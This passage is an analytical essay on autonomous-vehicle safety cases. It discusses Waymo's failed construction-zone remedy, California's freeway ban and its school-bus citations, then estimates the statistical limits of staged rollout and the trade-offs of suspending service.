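Waymo's remedy improved how the software recognises construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also gave remote staff more ways to help. But on 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's motorways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the earlier corrective actions. Waymo then suspended motorway driving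 elsewhere and filed a new recall. Claims Journal reports that the closed-lane events involved no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November.

It is not yet clear whether the June remedy was too weak or the November incursions had another cause. If the remedy was too weak, Waymo's evidence for it was insufficient. If there was another cause, the hazard analysis did not include it. These two problems would require different corrections to the safety case.

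In all three incidents, the car did something that would have been reasonable in another situation. It cleared the lane after a collision, made way for a bus or avoided another hazard on the motorway. A developer could have good evidence that its cars do each of these things well but no claim about which should take priority when they conflict.

### Public roads as the test site

The faults in these incidents became known on public roads. Critics object that this makes people part of an experiment they had not agreed to join. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

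Developers can reply that staged rollout limits the risk. They first release new software to a few cars or in a small area, and expand only if the indicators stay below their thresholds. This reduces the number of people a fault can harm, but it works as a test only if the fault shows up in the early stage and staff can withdraw the software before anything serious happens.

The school bus fault shows how demanding that is. The 12 citations came from very roughly 17 million miles, or 0.7 per million. If a tenth of the fleet had tried the release for three weeks, it would have driven about 600,000 miles, with a two in three chance of receiving no citations. A trial in July would have encountered hardly any school buses. A fault like Cruise's, even at the highest rate the company estimated, would have only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million miles. Staged rollout therefore protects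 people mainly from common faults, and the developer still has to find rare and severe ones by analysis and testing before release.

Another reply is that delay also harms people. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its fleet. Halting two million miles of driving a week would therefore lead to about six more injury crashes a week. This estimate assumes that the current software is as safe as the versions behind those figures, and that average human drivers in ordinary cars would drive the same miles instead. A new developer with no driverless record cannot make the argument in this form, because nobody has measured its system's safety benefit.

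The argument also assumes that the alternative is a complete halt. Suppose Waymo drove 20,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours when children use school buses. By the same figures, suspending only those trips would cause one extra injury crash about every four months. The district could reasonably accept that increase in return for removing a known danger to children, who gain little from the service and cannot choose whether a robotaxi passes their bus. Waymo has restricted motorway driving several times while still serving other streets, so a developer can often withdraw from the conditions in which a claim has failed without stopping the whole service.
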